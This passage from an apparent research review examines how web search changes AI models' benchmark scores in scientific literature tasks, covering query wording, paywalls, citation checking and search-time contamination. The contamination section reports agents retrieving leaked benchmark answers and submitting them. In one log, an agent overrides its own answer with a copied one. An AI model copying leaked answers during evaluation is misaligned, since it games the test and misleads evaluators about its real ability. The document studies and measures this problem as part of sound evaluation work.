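The 52 tasks in *TwinLab-Bench* come from real laboratory records. A model receives a laboratory's notes up to a certain date, designs further experiments and gets simulated readings based on the full records. It then writes a report, which another model scores against what the laboratory later found.

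In the tests without tools, Claude Opus 5.5 named the source of nine tasks but recalled none of the conclusions. Fable 5.2 named 16 sources and recalled one conclusion. So a model can recognise a study without recalling its findings, and searching for the paper should help most in those cases.

In the experiments, the models did not clearly score higher on tasks whose source paper they could name. Opus 5.5 scored 43.3 out of 100 on the nine tasks whose source it named and 43.2 on the 22 whose source it did not recognize. Fable 5.2 scored 49.0 on tasks whose source it named, 32.2 on those whose source it partly named and 58.7 on those whose source it did not name.

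The near-identical scores for Opus 5.5 don't rule out a large difference between the two groups. A report that misses any core point scores 0, so most scores are either 0 or close to 100. With that much variation and only 9 and 22 tasks in the groups, the 95% interval for the difference would extend roughly 36 points either way.

These runs also can't show whether recognition makes search more useful. The models could search the web, but Wan and Zhu blocked the source record for each task and discarded any run that received blocked text, so a model that recognized the source could not read it. Testing the claim would require running the same tasks with the source available and checking whether scores rose more on tasks whose source the model recognized.

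The main task in *PaperScorer* was to read a paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it. Konan and colleagues split the papers into those GPT-5.5 claimed to remember under at least one prompt and the rest, then compared its accuracy on the two groups.

| Papers | Claimed to remember | Did not claim to remember |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 58% of 121 | 65% of 78 |
| arXiv | 67% of 142 | 66% of 57 |

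Neither difference is statistically significant. When the model claimed to recall an ICLR decision, its accuracy was no better than chance with accepted and rejected papers weighted equally. It mostly answered "accept", which inflated its raw accuracy.

However, an acceptance decision is not a scientific finding, and models probably see a paper's main result in training far more often than the decision on it. The model was also given the whole paper. Konan and colleagues describe no search tool for these predictions, and they ran their separate tests of coding agents without internet access. One of their prompts was worded as if the model could look up the outcome, but this was only wording. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be familiar with a paper without knowing a particular fact about it, but it provides no evidence about how much retrieval helps.

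They also asked GPT-5.5 to continue each abstract from its title and found almost no overlap with the real text, at most 0.004 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Even abstracts on unrelated subjects would normally share more common words than that, so the model probably declined or wrote very little. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had not retained the contents.

### Fame, age and difficulty

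Recognised papers differ from other papers in ways that could cause a large difference in gains even without the proposed mechanism. Many websites discuss a famous paper, so an ordinary keyword search may find it, or a summary of its result, even if the model does not recognise it. For this reason, the judging instructions in *Inspire* treat very highly cited papers as low-value finds.

Recognition also varies with the novelty grade reviewers gave the work. Zyskind tested six current models on 150 ideas from conference submissions. The recognition check flagged 72% of the ideas with the highest grade and 33% of those with the lowest. If questions based on the most original papers differ in other ways, such as how clearly they state the problem, those differences will also affect the comparison.

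A paper's age and popularity are hard to separate. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, models with search completed 92.7% of reference fields correctly for popular papers and 65.0% for papers published after the models' training cutoffs. The study attributes the gap to heavy reliance on memory, but popular papers also have their details listed on more web pages. Both scores were measured with search, so they don't show which group gained more from it.

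Recognised and unrecognised questions may also differ in difficulty, which affects how much search can add. Evaluators should therefore compare questions with similar closed-book accuracy and, where possible, from the same field.

Checking a paper's publication date requires no extra runs, but it is a poor substitute for a recognition test because publication before the cutoff shows only that the paper could have been in the training data. Zyskind tested recall with questions from a dataset published in 2024, well before either model's release, yet Astra could not name 14 of the 40 papers and Sonnet could not name 12.

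In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave models the reference lists of 643 papers and asked them to propose each paper's central idea. Single models matched the real idea an average of 2.7 percentage points more often for papers published by March 22, 2026 than for later ones. They caution against attributing this difference to memory, because the two groups contain different papers and a different mix of fields. In machine learning, the difference was often absent or reversed. Chen and colleagues also had to infer some models' cutoffs from their release dates, so the division into earlier and later papers is approximate.

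*ScholarCatalyst* similarly compared 23 papers from 2025 with 23 from May to August 2026. It found no sign that stronger models benefited from the chance to see the source papers in training. This is some evidence against a large effect of memory, but with so few papers, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate one. Neither study tested whether a model recognised each paper, so averaging could hide a benefit limited to the recognised papers.

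### An experiment that would test the mechanism

The best way to separate the effect of recognition from that of fame is to take the questions whose source the model cannot name and add the paper's title to a random half of them. Random selection should make the two halves similar in fame, age and difficulty. The model would then answer every question both closed-book and with search.

Suppose adding the paper's title to the question raises closed-book accuracy from 30% to 33% and accuracy with search from 31% to 58%. Search would then add 25 points with the title and 1 point without it, which would be strong evidence that the model had lacked a precise query when it didn't have the title. The closed-book runs are necessary because a title can also raise accuracy without search, by hinting at the answer or helping the model recall it.

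If the gain stayed near 1 point even with the title, the evaluator could supply the paper itself to see whether the model had failed to find the paper or failed to use it. *Re²Math* (2026), which tests whether models can find the theorems that research-level proofs depend on, includes such a diagnostic, which gives the model the correct source.

The evaluator could also block the source paper and compare the results with runs in which the model can open it. If the gains depend on recognising the paper, blocking it should remove most of the gain on questions where the model recognises it and make little difference on the others. The block would have to cover reviews, summaries and other copies of the result, because a model that recognises the paper can search for those too.

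## Finding a relevant paper that the model cannot name

A model that can't name a paper has to search for it by description, which is much harder than searching by title. The description may use different words from the paper, or depend on a detail that the search engine hasn't indexed. For an unsolved problem, the most useful paper may be about another subject. Each of these difficulties lowers *f*, the chance that search finds a usable source.

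### Descriptions that use different words

Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search*, measured how much the wording of a query affects whether models find the right paper. They chose 70 papers from seven preprint servers and had Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro write a basic, an intermediate and an expert query for each, none of which gave the title. For *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the basic query asked how words and symbols can acquire meaning from perception, while the expert query listed terms such as "proximal sensory projections" and "Chinese dictionary analogy". Eight models with a web search tool found the right paper for 6.2% of the basic queries, 27.5% of the intermediate ones and 48.2% of the expert ones.

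The expert queries contain distinctive clues from the target papers, so a specialist who had never read a paper might not have been able to write its query. The basic queries are vague enough to fit many papers, but a search that returned a different good paper on the same topic counted as a failure, so the 6.2% understates how often a basic query finds something useful. All eight models can run on a laboratory's own computers, and none is a frontier model. The researchers also say that the success labels still need validation. Even so, every model did better at each successive level, and labeling errors could not easily explain a nearly eightfold difference.

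The questions in *AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) deliberately omit words that would help a search find the paper. Annotators chose computer science papers that models were unlikely to remember, typically with 10 to 100 citations. They read each paper in full, collected minor details while avoiding its main claims and dataset names, and reworded those details so that a keyword search would not match them. One question mentions an earlier preprint on "predicting ordered point sequences along elongated visual structures". This probably means tracing lane markings on a road, and a model has to guess the ordinary term before a keyword search can help.

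The best model in the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 9.39% of the 600 questions correctly. For 60 of the questions, the correct answer is that no matching paper exists. A system that always gave that answer would score 10%, higher than any of the models compared. OpenAI's GPT Deep Research, a commercial product, did better, correctly answering 11 of a random sample of 50 questions (22%, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 35%).

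Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on the 540 questions that have a matching paper. The model scored 17.8% when told to search with the full text of the question and 24.6% when it wrote its own short keyword queries, a difference of 6.8 points (95% interval 2.6 to 11.1). With keywords, the matching paper appeared in the results for 88% of the questions, compared with 38% for the full question, although the model often didn't open it.

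Li and Zhao's search tool covered the titles and abstracts of 3.16 million papers but the full text of only 7,703, and half of those were answers to questions in *AutoResearchBench*. A clue from the body of a target paper could therefore match far fewer competing papers than it would in a real search, so the rise from 9.39% to 24.6% doesn't show that search agents have become two or three times better.

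### Details that the index does not contain

A search engine can match only the text in its index. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A search for the exact phrase returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers full text. Most articles that use the phrase mention it only in passing, so a search of abstracts is likely to miss them however well the model words its query.

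Full text helped less in *AutoResearchBench*, where the wording was also a problem. Four models averaged 5.42% with a tool that could search and open full papers, and 3.97% with ordinary web search. All four did better with the full-text tool, but the average difference was only about nine questions out of 600. The two tools may also rank their results differently, so full text may not account for the whole difference.

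Searching for longer did not reliably help either. GPT-5.4 scored 7.44% with an average of six rounds of searching and reading, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 4.69% with 27. These are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that extra rounds are useless. Xiong and colleagues ran some models up to 16 times on the same questions and found that the chance of at least one success rose considerably. They infer that the models can often find the right paper, but that a single run may follow the wrong line of search.

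A model that already has one relevant paper can follow its references instead of guessing keywords. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that reading a whole paper and working outward through its bibliography found about ten times as much of the relevant literature as keyword queries to a paper index. Such tests usually count a result as relevant if the starting paper cites it, which would favor a method that reads the bibliography. The method also needs a starting paper, which a model given only a question may not have.

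### Useful papers that do not resemble the question

Many search tools deal with differences in vocabulary by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The tool computes an embedding for every paper in advance, usually from the title and abstract, and another for the query. It then ranks the papers by a measure such as cosine similarity:

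similarity = (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|)

Here **q** is the query's embedding and **p** is the paper's. The value is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A search for "heart attack" can therefore find a paper that uses only the term "myocardial infarction". But embeddings don't solve the problem of finding a useful paper on a different topic from the question.

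*ScholarCatalyst* tests how often this matters. For 207 recent computer science papers, the lead authors confirmed or rewrote 894 questions to reflect what they were asking early in each project. They then marked which earlier papers had helped or could have helped. Nearly half of the papers they selected came from outside the project's subject area. The papers they rejected were at least as similar to the question as the ones they selected, by both shared words and embeddings.

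Every rejected paper had either appeared in the finished paper's reference list or ranked highly in a search, so all were already close to the topic. The result shows that similarity can't pick out the useful papers from a group of related ones, but it can still separate that group from most of the 191,000 papers in the collection.

The best embedding search placed 48% of the useful papers in its first 20 results, while an agent built on GPT-4.1, which could search repeatedly, scored 42%. The two scores come from different embedding models, although *ScholarCatalyst* presents them as a comparison between an agent and the search tool it uses. The agent searched with Gemini Embedding 2, which finds about 44% by itself, averaged over all the questions. The 48% came from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which may have been favored because it also helped choose the papers that the authors judged. Repeated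 searching seems not to have helped this agent, but there is little evidence that it made the results worse.

The agent's searches never returned 54% of the useful papers. Some of these were probably further down the list, because the first 100 results of a single embedding search contain about 68% of the useful papers on average. Rewording the question did not reliably help. When GPT-4.1 expanded the query or split it into several, the share found in the first 20 results changed by between −5 and +4 points. When it wrote an imaginary abstract and searched for similar papers, the share fell by 17 to 22 points, perhaps because the abstract described a wrong solution and the search looked for papers that matched it.

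GPT-4.1 is an old model, chosen because its training ended before the projects' papers appeared. Claude Fable 5.1 is far stronger and may have seen those papers in training, but it found only about half of the useful earlier work.

Information from the finished paper helped more. An agent built on Gemini 3.7 Flash found 39% of the useful papers for the projects' central questions. It found 50% with the finished paper's title and abstract, and 74% with the reference list. The same model could name only 31% when it had the title and abstract but no search tool. So the title and abstract seem to have helped mainly by guiding the search, which fits the idea that recognizing a paper leads to better queries. On narrower questions about one subfield, however, the title and abstract raised the share of useful papers found only from 47% to 49%.

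### Surfacing, selecting and ranking

A model can score low on a literature search because its searches didn't return the relevant papers, because it didn't submit them, or because it ranked them too low. *Inspire* separates these three steps. Each of its 476 problems comes from a published computer science paper, with the solution removed. The model searches literature published at least three months before that paper and submits up to ten results. A result counts as relevant if the paper cites it and builds on it.

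The score gives more credit for important papers and for papers near the top of the list. A perfect list scores 1. The "surfaced" column shows the best score possible with everything the model's searches returned. The "selected" column shows the best score possible with the papers the model submitted, and the "final" column shows the score for the order it chose.

| Model | Surfaced | Selected | Final | Problems with no relevant paper surfaced |
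|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.480 | 0.386 | 0.284 | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.323 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.326 | 0.233 | 0.164 | 30.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.290 | 0.218 | 0.151 | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.184 | 0.148 | 0.110 | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.153 | 0.119 | 0.082 | 56.1% |

Claude Opus 5 lost 0.520 at the first step, 0.094 at the second and 0.102 at the third. Perfect selection and ranking would have raised its score from 0.284 to 0.480, but a higher score would have required different searches. The first loss probably overstates how much useful literature the model missed, because a problem can have several good solutions and papers that would have led to a different one get no credit.

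The first step also depends on the model, not just the search engine. The researchers trained the Qwen model on successful searches for earlier problems, then tested it again with the same search tool. Its improved searches brought up papers that had already been in the collection. Its surfaced score rose from 0.153 to 0.251, and the share of problems for which it surfaced nothing relevant fell from 56.1% to 29.4%.

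Finding one relevant paper is much easier than finding several. Claude Opus 5 submitted at least one relevant paper for 72% of the problems, but among problems with at least three relevant papers, it submitted three or more for only 32%. Search may therefore help much less with a question that requires combining several papers than with one that a single paper can answer.

### Papers behind a login

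Even a perfect query fails if the model can't reach the text. The "Spanish plume" test measures this problem well because the query was an exact phrase, so the models didn't have to think of a good description. The benchmark was a published review of 102 articles that use the phrase. Codex and Claude Code, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that can control a web browser, each searched twice with the same prompt, first without library access and then with a browser signed in to the University of Manchester's subscriptions.

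With the login, Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. Most of the improvement came from journals on the publisher Wiley's site, where each agent ended with 53 of 62 articles. Each condition had only one run, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain changes this large.

The agents also faced barriers other than subscriptions. Articles in the American Meteorological Society's journals become free to read after a year, but the society's site blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so without the login Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there. Codex, which the site didn't block, found eight. Google Scholar interrupted both agents, and Wiley offers the text of many older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, which a text search can't match. Al Kalbani and colleagues cleared the browser's cookies before the runs without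 a login, so the signed-in browser may have gotten past some automated checks as well as paywalls.

A retrieval gain measured without subscriptions could therefore be much too low for a university researcher but about right for a member of the public. An evaluator should report which logins the model had and which sites blocked it. Otherwise, a difference between two models' gains may only reflect which publishers' sites each model could access.

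### When the task names the source

All of these difficulties arise before the model has identified the paper. If the task names the source, *f* can be high even for a paper the model has never seen. Retrieval should then help most on unfamiliar material, as supplying the paper did in Zyskind's test.

Checking citations is a task of this kind, because a manuscript's reference list names the papers to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, including 45 citation errors in each field. Some changed a number from the cited paper, some credited a method to the wrong paper and some reversed a conclusion. The table shows how many citation errors different AI reviewers caught when given detailed instructions.

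| Reviewer | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 18% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no tools | 21% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tools | 11% | 27% |
| Claude Code, retrieval optional | 27% | 60% |
| Skepthical, retrieval required | 47% | 53% |

Zubeldia and colleagues built Skepthical, which retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and checks the manuscript's claims against them. It beat GPT-5.5 by 28 points in astrophysics but trailed it by 4 points in machine learning, where the difference was well within chance. Claude Code could have fetched papers from arXiv, but according to its logs it never did so for the astrophysics preprints.

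The likely explanation is that the models know the machine learning literature better and could judge many of its citations from memory. The machine learning errors also included more that a reader who knew the field could have rejected without opening the cited paper (14 of 45, compared with only 4 in astrophysics). Together, the three models without tools caught 17% of the errors in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning. If the machine learning errors had contained the same mix of types as the astrophysics errors, the 47% would have been about 40%, so the mix explains roughly a quarter of the gap. This estimate is approximate because Claude sorted the errors in a single pass and different models had planted them in the two fields.

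Knowing the literature was also not enough to catch most errors. When the prompt was only a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 22% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 29% in machine learning. Most of its advantage in machine learning appeared only when the prompt specified what to check.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Skepthical combines models from three companies and makes many more calls than a single reviewer. In a breakdown of its reviews, the part that reads the cited papers identified 11 of the 21 citation errors Skepthical caught in astrophysics. The other 10 are 22% of all the errors, close to the share GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 caught without tools. Retrieval may therefore account for most of Skepthical's lead, but confirming this would require a run with that part switched off.

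A second case comes from research on flexible sensors made with conductive fibers. For *From Papers to Mechanisms*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about particular papers, and several of these questions include a paper's title. They also wrote a separate set of 200 questions with all titles and identifiers removed. Ten models answered using different sources, including MS³, a database the researchers built from 13,689 papers on these sensors. Another language model graded the answers for scientific correctness, and the table shows the average scores.

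| Source | Questions with some titles | Questions without titles |
|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 28.1 | not tested |
| Web search | 55.6 | 53.6 |
| Full text of the target paper | 76.7 | not tested |
| MS³ | 82.5 | 55.6 |
| Web search and MS³ | not tested | 60.1 |

The first set covered material that was largely unfamiliar to the models, and web search still raised their scores by 27.5 points. This is a large gain, a little over half of what they gained from the full text of the right paper. The search was fairly limited, with at most three queries and four scholarly sources per question.

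The scores on the first set may come from only 30 of its 300 questions. Every individual model's average matches a whole number of points out of 120, the maximum total for 30 questions graded from 0 to 4. Averages over all 300 questions would almost certainly not fit this pattern.

The score with MS³ was 27 points lower on the second set, which leaves out the titles, than on the first, while the score with web search was only 2 points lower. MS³ looks up quoted titles by exact match, so it lost an advantage it had on the first set. But half of the second set falls outside the subject MS³ covers, which could explain much of the drop.

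The web result is also unclear, because titles may matter little to web search or the questions without titles may have been easier in other ways. Many of those questions ask about a topic rather than a particular paper, so a model could answer more of them from general knowledge. There is no closed-book score for the set without titles, so the gain from search on it is unknown.

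## When search finds the published answer

Search-time contamination occurs when a search during the test returns the test question, its answer or the published solution. People post test questions and answers on data-sharing sites, homework forums and social media, and a model that opens such a page can copy the answer.

A model may also have memorized answers in training, but this raises its score both with and without search, so it doesn't inflate the retrieval gain. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly closed-book, and search legitimately corrects another 10. If the model also copies 10 answers from the web, its score with search rises from 60 to 70, and the gain rises from 10 points to 20. If it had memorized those 10 answers instead, it would score 60 closed-book and 70 with search, so the gain would still be 10. In the formula for the retrieval gain, memorization raises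 *a*, the closed-book accuracy, while contamination raises *f* and usually also *u*, because a page that states the answer takes little reasoning to use.

### The first measurement

Han, Mankikar and colleagues published the first measurement in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (August 2025). They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They then looked for copies of the tests on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The developers of Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to the official copies there, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers.

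The agents retrieved a copy of the data set, answers included, for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA. The paper summarizes these rates as approximately 3%. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, compared it with the one in the copied data set and submitted the data set's answer.

On Humanity's Last Exam, two of the agents scored higher on the affected questions than on the rest, one by more than 10 points and the other by more than 20. There was no such gap on GPQA. These comparisons are between different questions, so the results could be due to differences in difficulty as much as to copying. Han and colleagues therefore reran the affected questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed that one agent had benefited from the copies of GPQA, which was not apparent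 from the first comparison.

A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the total score by about half a point. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's strongest agent on Humanity's Last Exam, so copies on Hugging Face explain very little of that gain, though half a point can still change the ranking of two closely matched models.

The 3% figure may understate total contamination, because the detector checked only for Hugging Face addresses containing the test's name. It also doesn't apply to every search product. Han and colleagues found that agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's data previews.

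### Three levels of contamination

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (June 2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face and checked what the retrieved pages contained. They distinguish three levels of contamination.

| Level | What the agent retrieves | Method of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | A search result whose address suggests a copy of the test or a site with exam questions | Match the address against a list of sites and keywords |
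| Question context | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Find the longest stretch of text shared with the question and divide it by the question's length |
| Explicit answer | A page with both the question and its correct answer | Have a language model compare the page with the question and answer |

The method for benchmark metadata is very broad because its keywords include "question", "quiz" and "test", which also appear in the addresses of many harmless pages. The method for explicit answers is much more precise. Human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged on one question set. On part of another set, it caught 83% of the cases that people had found.

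In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They report that contamination can inflate performance by up to 4%. This figure seems to come from 149 biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 and 20.8% on the 77 for which no search result had a suspicious web address.

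The agent scored 8.4 points higher on the 72 flagged questions than on the other 77, but this is weak evidence that leaked answers inflated its score, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −5 to 22 points. The agent retrieved an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most about 2 points to its score.

The paper's counts allow a more direct estimate. The table shows how much search raised the agent's score on each set, and how much the score falls when questions with an explicit answer are left out.

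| Question set | Gain from search (points) | Questions with an explicit answer retrieved | Fall in score without them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 14.9 | 507 of 2,089 | 2.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 12.2 | 23 of 2,450 | 0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 9.4 | 3 of 149 | 1.5 |
| Medbullets | 3.0 | 9 of 298 | 0.4 |
| MMLU (medical part) | 2.9 | 42 of 544 | 0.2 |
| MedQA | 2.3 | 34 of 1,273 | 0.2 |

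These estimates assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others. MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, has by far the most leaks. The agent answered 95% of the leaked questions correctly. If it would have answered 72% of them correctly without search, the same as its overall score without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points, little more than a third of the gain from search.

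Judging by the logs, the agent almost certainly used the answers it found. On MedMCQA, its current answer was correct in 19% of cases at the step when it retrieved an explicit answer, and in 79% one step later. Some websites list the options in a different order, so the agent sometimes chose the wrong option first and then corrected itself.

Finding the question without its answer had no such benefit. The agent answered 62% of those MedMCQA questions correctly, compared with 87% overall, probably because it searched longer on questions it found hard and so had more chances to come across their text. Counting every such page as an unfair advantage would therefore overstate the problem.

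Leaks can be frequent and still inflate a score only slightly. Gemini Deep Research, a Google product, opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. But it scored 97% without search and 99% with it, so the leaks can have added very little.

### When the source paper contains the answer

These studies mostly count copies of test questions. The detector for explicit answers flags a research paper only if it contains both the question's exact text and the answer. Han and colleagues count only material derived from the test itself as contamination, which also excludes a paper published before the test existed. But a paper used to write a question often contains the answer in different words, so a contamination rate of 3% doesn't measure how often models found answers this way.

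Whether it is a problem for the model to find the published answer depends on the purpose of the test. A doctor who asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure wants the model to find the trial that measured it. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model could have predicted the trial's result can't tell once the model has read it.

It can be unclear whether retrieving a published answer counts as contamination. Wang and colleagues tested an agent from the company Valyu that draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The agent retrieved leaked answers on none of 100 MedQA questions, but on 65 of 100 questions from PubMedQA, the biomedical set on which Huang and colleagues compared sources. The figure of 65 comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text gives 78%. PubMedQA is designed to be answered with the source paper's abstract at hand, so the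 agent may simply have found the document that the test would normally supply. This would be contamination in a closed-book test of medical knowledge, but a success in a test of searching and reading.

The same uncertainty affects a test of mathematical proofs. *PACE* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of the same name that uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to write proofs. The agent tried to prove 51 theorems and smaller results from 24 recent applied mathematics papers. It received each statement without its proof and worked under three levels of access.

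| Access | Proof Score | Complete proofs (of 51) |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 18 |
| Frozen retrieval | 75.16 | 20 |
| Live web | 80.82 | 29 |

The Proof Score is an average out of 100 that gives credit for partial proofs, so an incomplete proof can still score well. Each task has 6 to 17 checkpoints, which the agent cannot see, with weights that add up to 100. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, grades the claims in each checkpoint from 0 to 4. A program then converts the grades to points and subtracts 3, 10 or 30 points for each additional gap in the argument.

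Switching from frozen retrieval to the live web added 5.7 points, but Miao and colleagues warn that live sources can include the published solutions. Every task restates a published result, so searching for the task's wording could lead to the paper that proves the result.

But the live web also gave the agent the full text of older papers, along with textbooks, lecture notes and later work on related problems. The frozen search had returned only titles, abstracts and basic details of arXiv papers from before the solution was public. An abstract may mention a useful lemma, but the agent may need the full paper to learn the exact conditions under which the lemma holds. Reading that paper is ordinary research, so not all of the 5.7 points can be called leakage.

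The average score can't distinguish between these explanations. A gain of 5.7 points per task over 51 tasks is about 290 points in total. Ten copied proofs would account for that gain if each raised a task's score from 70 to 100, and so would better background reading that added 6 points to nearly every task.

The number of complete proofs is some evidence of copying. It rose by two when the agent gained frozen retrieval and by nine on the live web, and a copied proof is more likely to be complete than one the agent assembled itself. However, a single lemma from an older paper can also fill the last gap in a proof. With one submission per task in each condition, the rise of two could easily be due to chance. The rise of nine is statistically significant by McNemar's exact test only if the result changed on no more than 17 of the 51 tasks. That test treats the tasks as independent, although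 several often come from the same paper.

A fourth condition, with full papers in the frozen collection, could help explain the 5.7 points. If the agent scored 79, about 3.8 points would come from reading older papers in full, and the remaining 1.8 from later papers, other kinds of sources and retrieved solutions. The evaluator could then block the 24 source papers and all copies of their proofs on the live web to see how much of the 1.8 points remained. Logs of the pages the agent opened would also help, as they did in OpenFrontiers.

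### Restricting what the model can find

The simplest remedy is to switch search off. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) did this when testing whether models can predict the outcomes of experiments. Its 405 questions come from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025, so a model with search could have found the relevant paper and read the result instead of predicting it.

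Turning off search rules out search-time contamination, but it also makes it impossible to measure what search adds and withholds the earlier literature that a scientist would normally consult. Sehwag and colleagues partly made up for the missing literature by giving models background facts that experts had selected, mostly from earlier studies that the source paper cited. The facts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, while the models' scores ranged from 14% to 26%. This suggests that legitimate background material helps modestly, although a model that had to search for the facts might not find them.

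Switching search off doesn't remove answers a model memorized in training. *SciPredict* used questions newer than the training data of the models it tested, but they aren't necessarily new to later models. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it may have seen many of the source papers in training.

A date-limited collection keeps the older literature available, but the choice of date matters. Han and colleagues limited one of their experiments to pages from before each test's release. This should exclude copies and discussions of the test, but it leaves in any source paper that appeared earlier. Miao and colleagues instead set a limit for each source paper, no later than the earliest known date on which the answer was public. This should exclude the source paper as well, though an earlier publication of the result could remain if they missed it.

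Date limits also depend on reliable dates. Perplexity's filter, which Han and colleagues used, relies on each page's metadata and can let undated pages through. Checking every document's date is safer, but it restricts the collection to sources with good date records, such as the arXiv abstracts used in PACE. Any date limit also removes legitimate later work, so the measured gain may be lower than what users would get today.

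A blocklist excludes pages known to contain answers and leaves most of the current web available. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 prints the blocklist of more than 50 entries that it used for Humanity's Last Exam. Some entries cover whole sites, such as Hugging Face and the homework site Course Hero, while others cover a single paper, social media post or discussion thread. The list's length and variety suggest that Anthropic added many entries only after finding a leak, and the model will still be able to reach pages with answers that nobody has noticed.

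Broad blocklist entries also remove useful pages. Blocking all of Hugging Face removes technical documentation along with the test data, and blocking a homework site may remove a useful explanation of a standard method. Narrow entries avoid this but miss copies at other addresses.

Filtering by content can catch some of those copies. For BrowseComp, the set of look-up puzzles, Anthropic also blocks any page that contains the test's name, but this misses copies that leave the name out. Test developers sometimes add a unique marker string to their data so that others can recognize copies, but Han and colleagues found that people had removed it from some copies of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

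### Checking transcripts afterwards

An evaluator can also let the model search and then look for copied answers in the transcripts. This can catch leaks on pages that no blocklist covers. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic has another model check the transcripts and marks answers wrong if they are confirmed to be copied.

The reviewer can miss cases. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an earlier version of this process, in which staff manually checked the transcripts that a model had flagged. These checks couldn't catch cases the model had missed. An improved detector later found three more cases on Humanity's Last Exam, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

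As the OpenFrontiers results showed, marking every copied answer wrong can lower the score too much. When Anthropic found 11 leaked answers in a multi-agent BrowseComp run, it blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly. The score fell by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. Eleven questions are too few for a precise estimate, but rerunning the affected questions is fairer than automatically marking them wrong.

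Transcript review takes time and money. Wang and colleagues spent $221 on automated judging, compared with $384 on running their main agent. Reviewers also need complete transcripts, which outside evaluators often can't get. Wang and colleagues could see only the final answers, summaries and visited URLs for the commercial agents they tested.

Anthropic blocks sources that discuss Humanity's Last Exam, and its reviewer looks for answers taken from such sources. Neither method is designed to catch a model that finds the answer in the original research paper, so the model still gets credit. This is reasonable if the score is meant to measure research with tools, but the gain then includes any answers the model looked up.

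### Unpublished and recent questions

Keeping the questions private prevents anyone from posting copies of them. RiemannBench, a Surge AI test that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 5, has only 25 private problems in advanced mathematics, so each one is worth 4 points. Outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and Anthropic found and corrected minor issues in the reference answers and grading during its tests.

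Even if an evaluator keeps a question private, a search can find the answer when it comes from a paper published online. Testing can also make the questions public, since the model may put their text into its search queries. Han and colleagues point out that publishing an agent's search logs can spread a test's contents further.

Another partial solution is to use very recent questions, which are unlikely to appear in any model's training data or on a homework site. ArXivMath does this by adding new problems every month, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the June 2026 problems, which were added after the model's knowledge cutoff.

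The preprints the problems are based on are already online by the time of the test, and their abstracts may state the answers. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.8% without tools and 91.3% with them, a difference of one correct answer in 196 attempts. That result shows no sign of large-scale copying, but a model that already solves nine in ten problems has little to gain from copying.

Questions about recent facts also go out of date. *LiveBrowseComp* depends on facts from the previous 90 days, so its developers would have to keep replacing its questions. Writing new questions is expensive in specialist science. Sehwag and colleagues spent $336,000, or about $830 per question, and 7,380 hours of expert time on *SciPredict*. An evaluator who wants to allow live search and still test reasoning needs questions with unpublished answers, such as the results of recently finished experiments, and can use them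 only until those answers are published.

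## When search results are ignored or mislead the model

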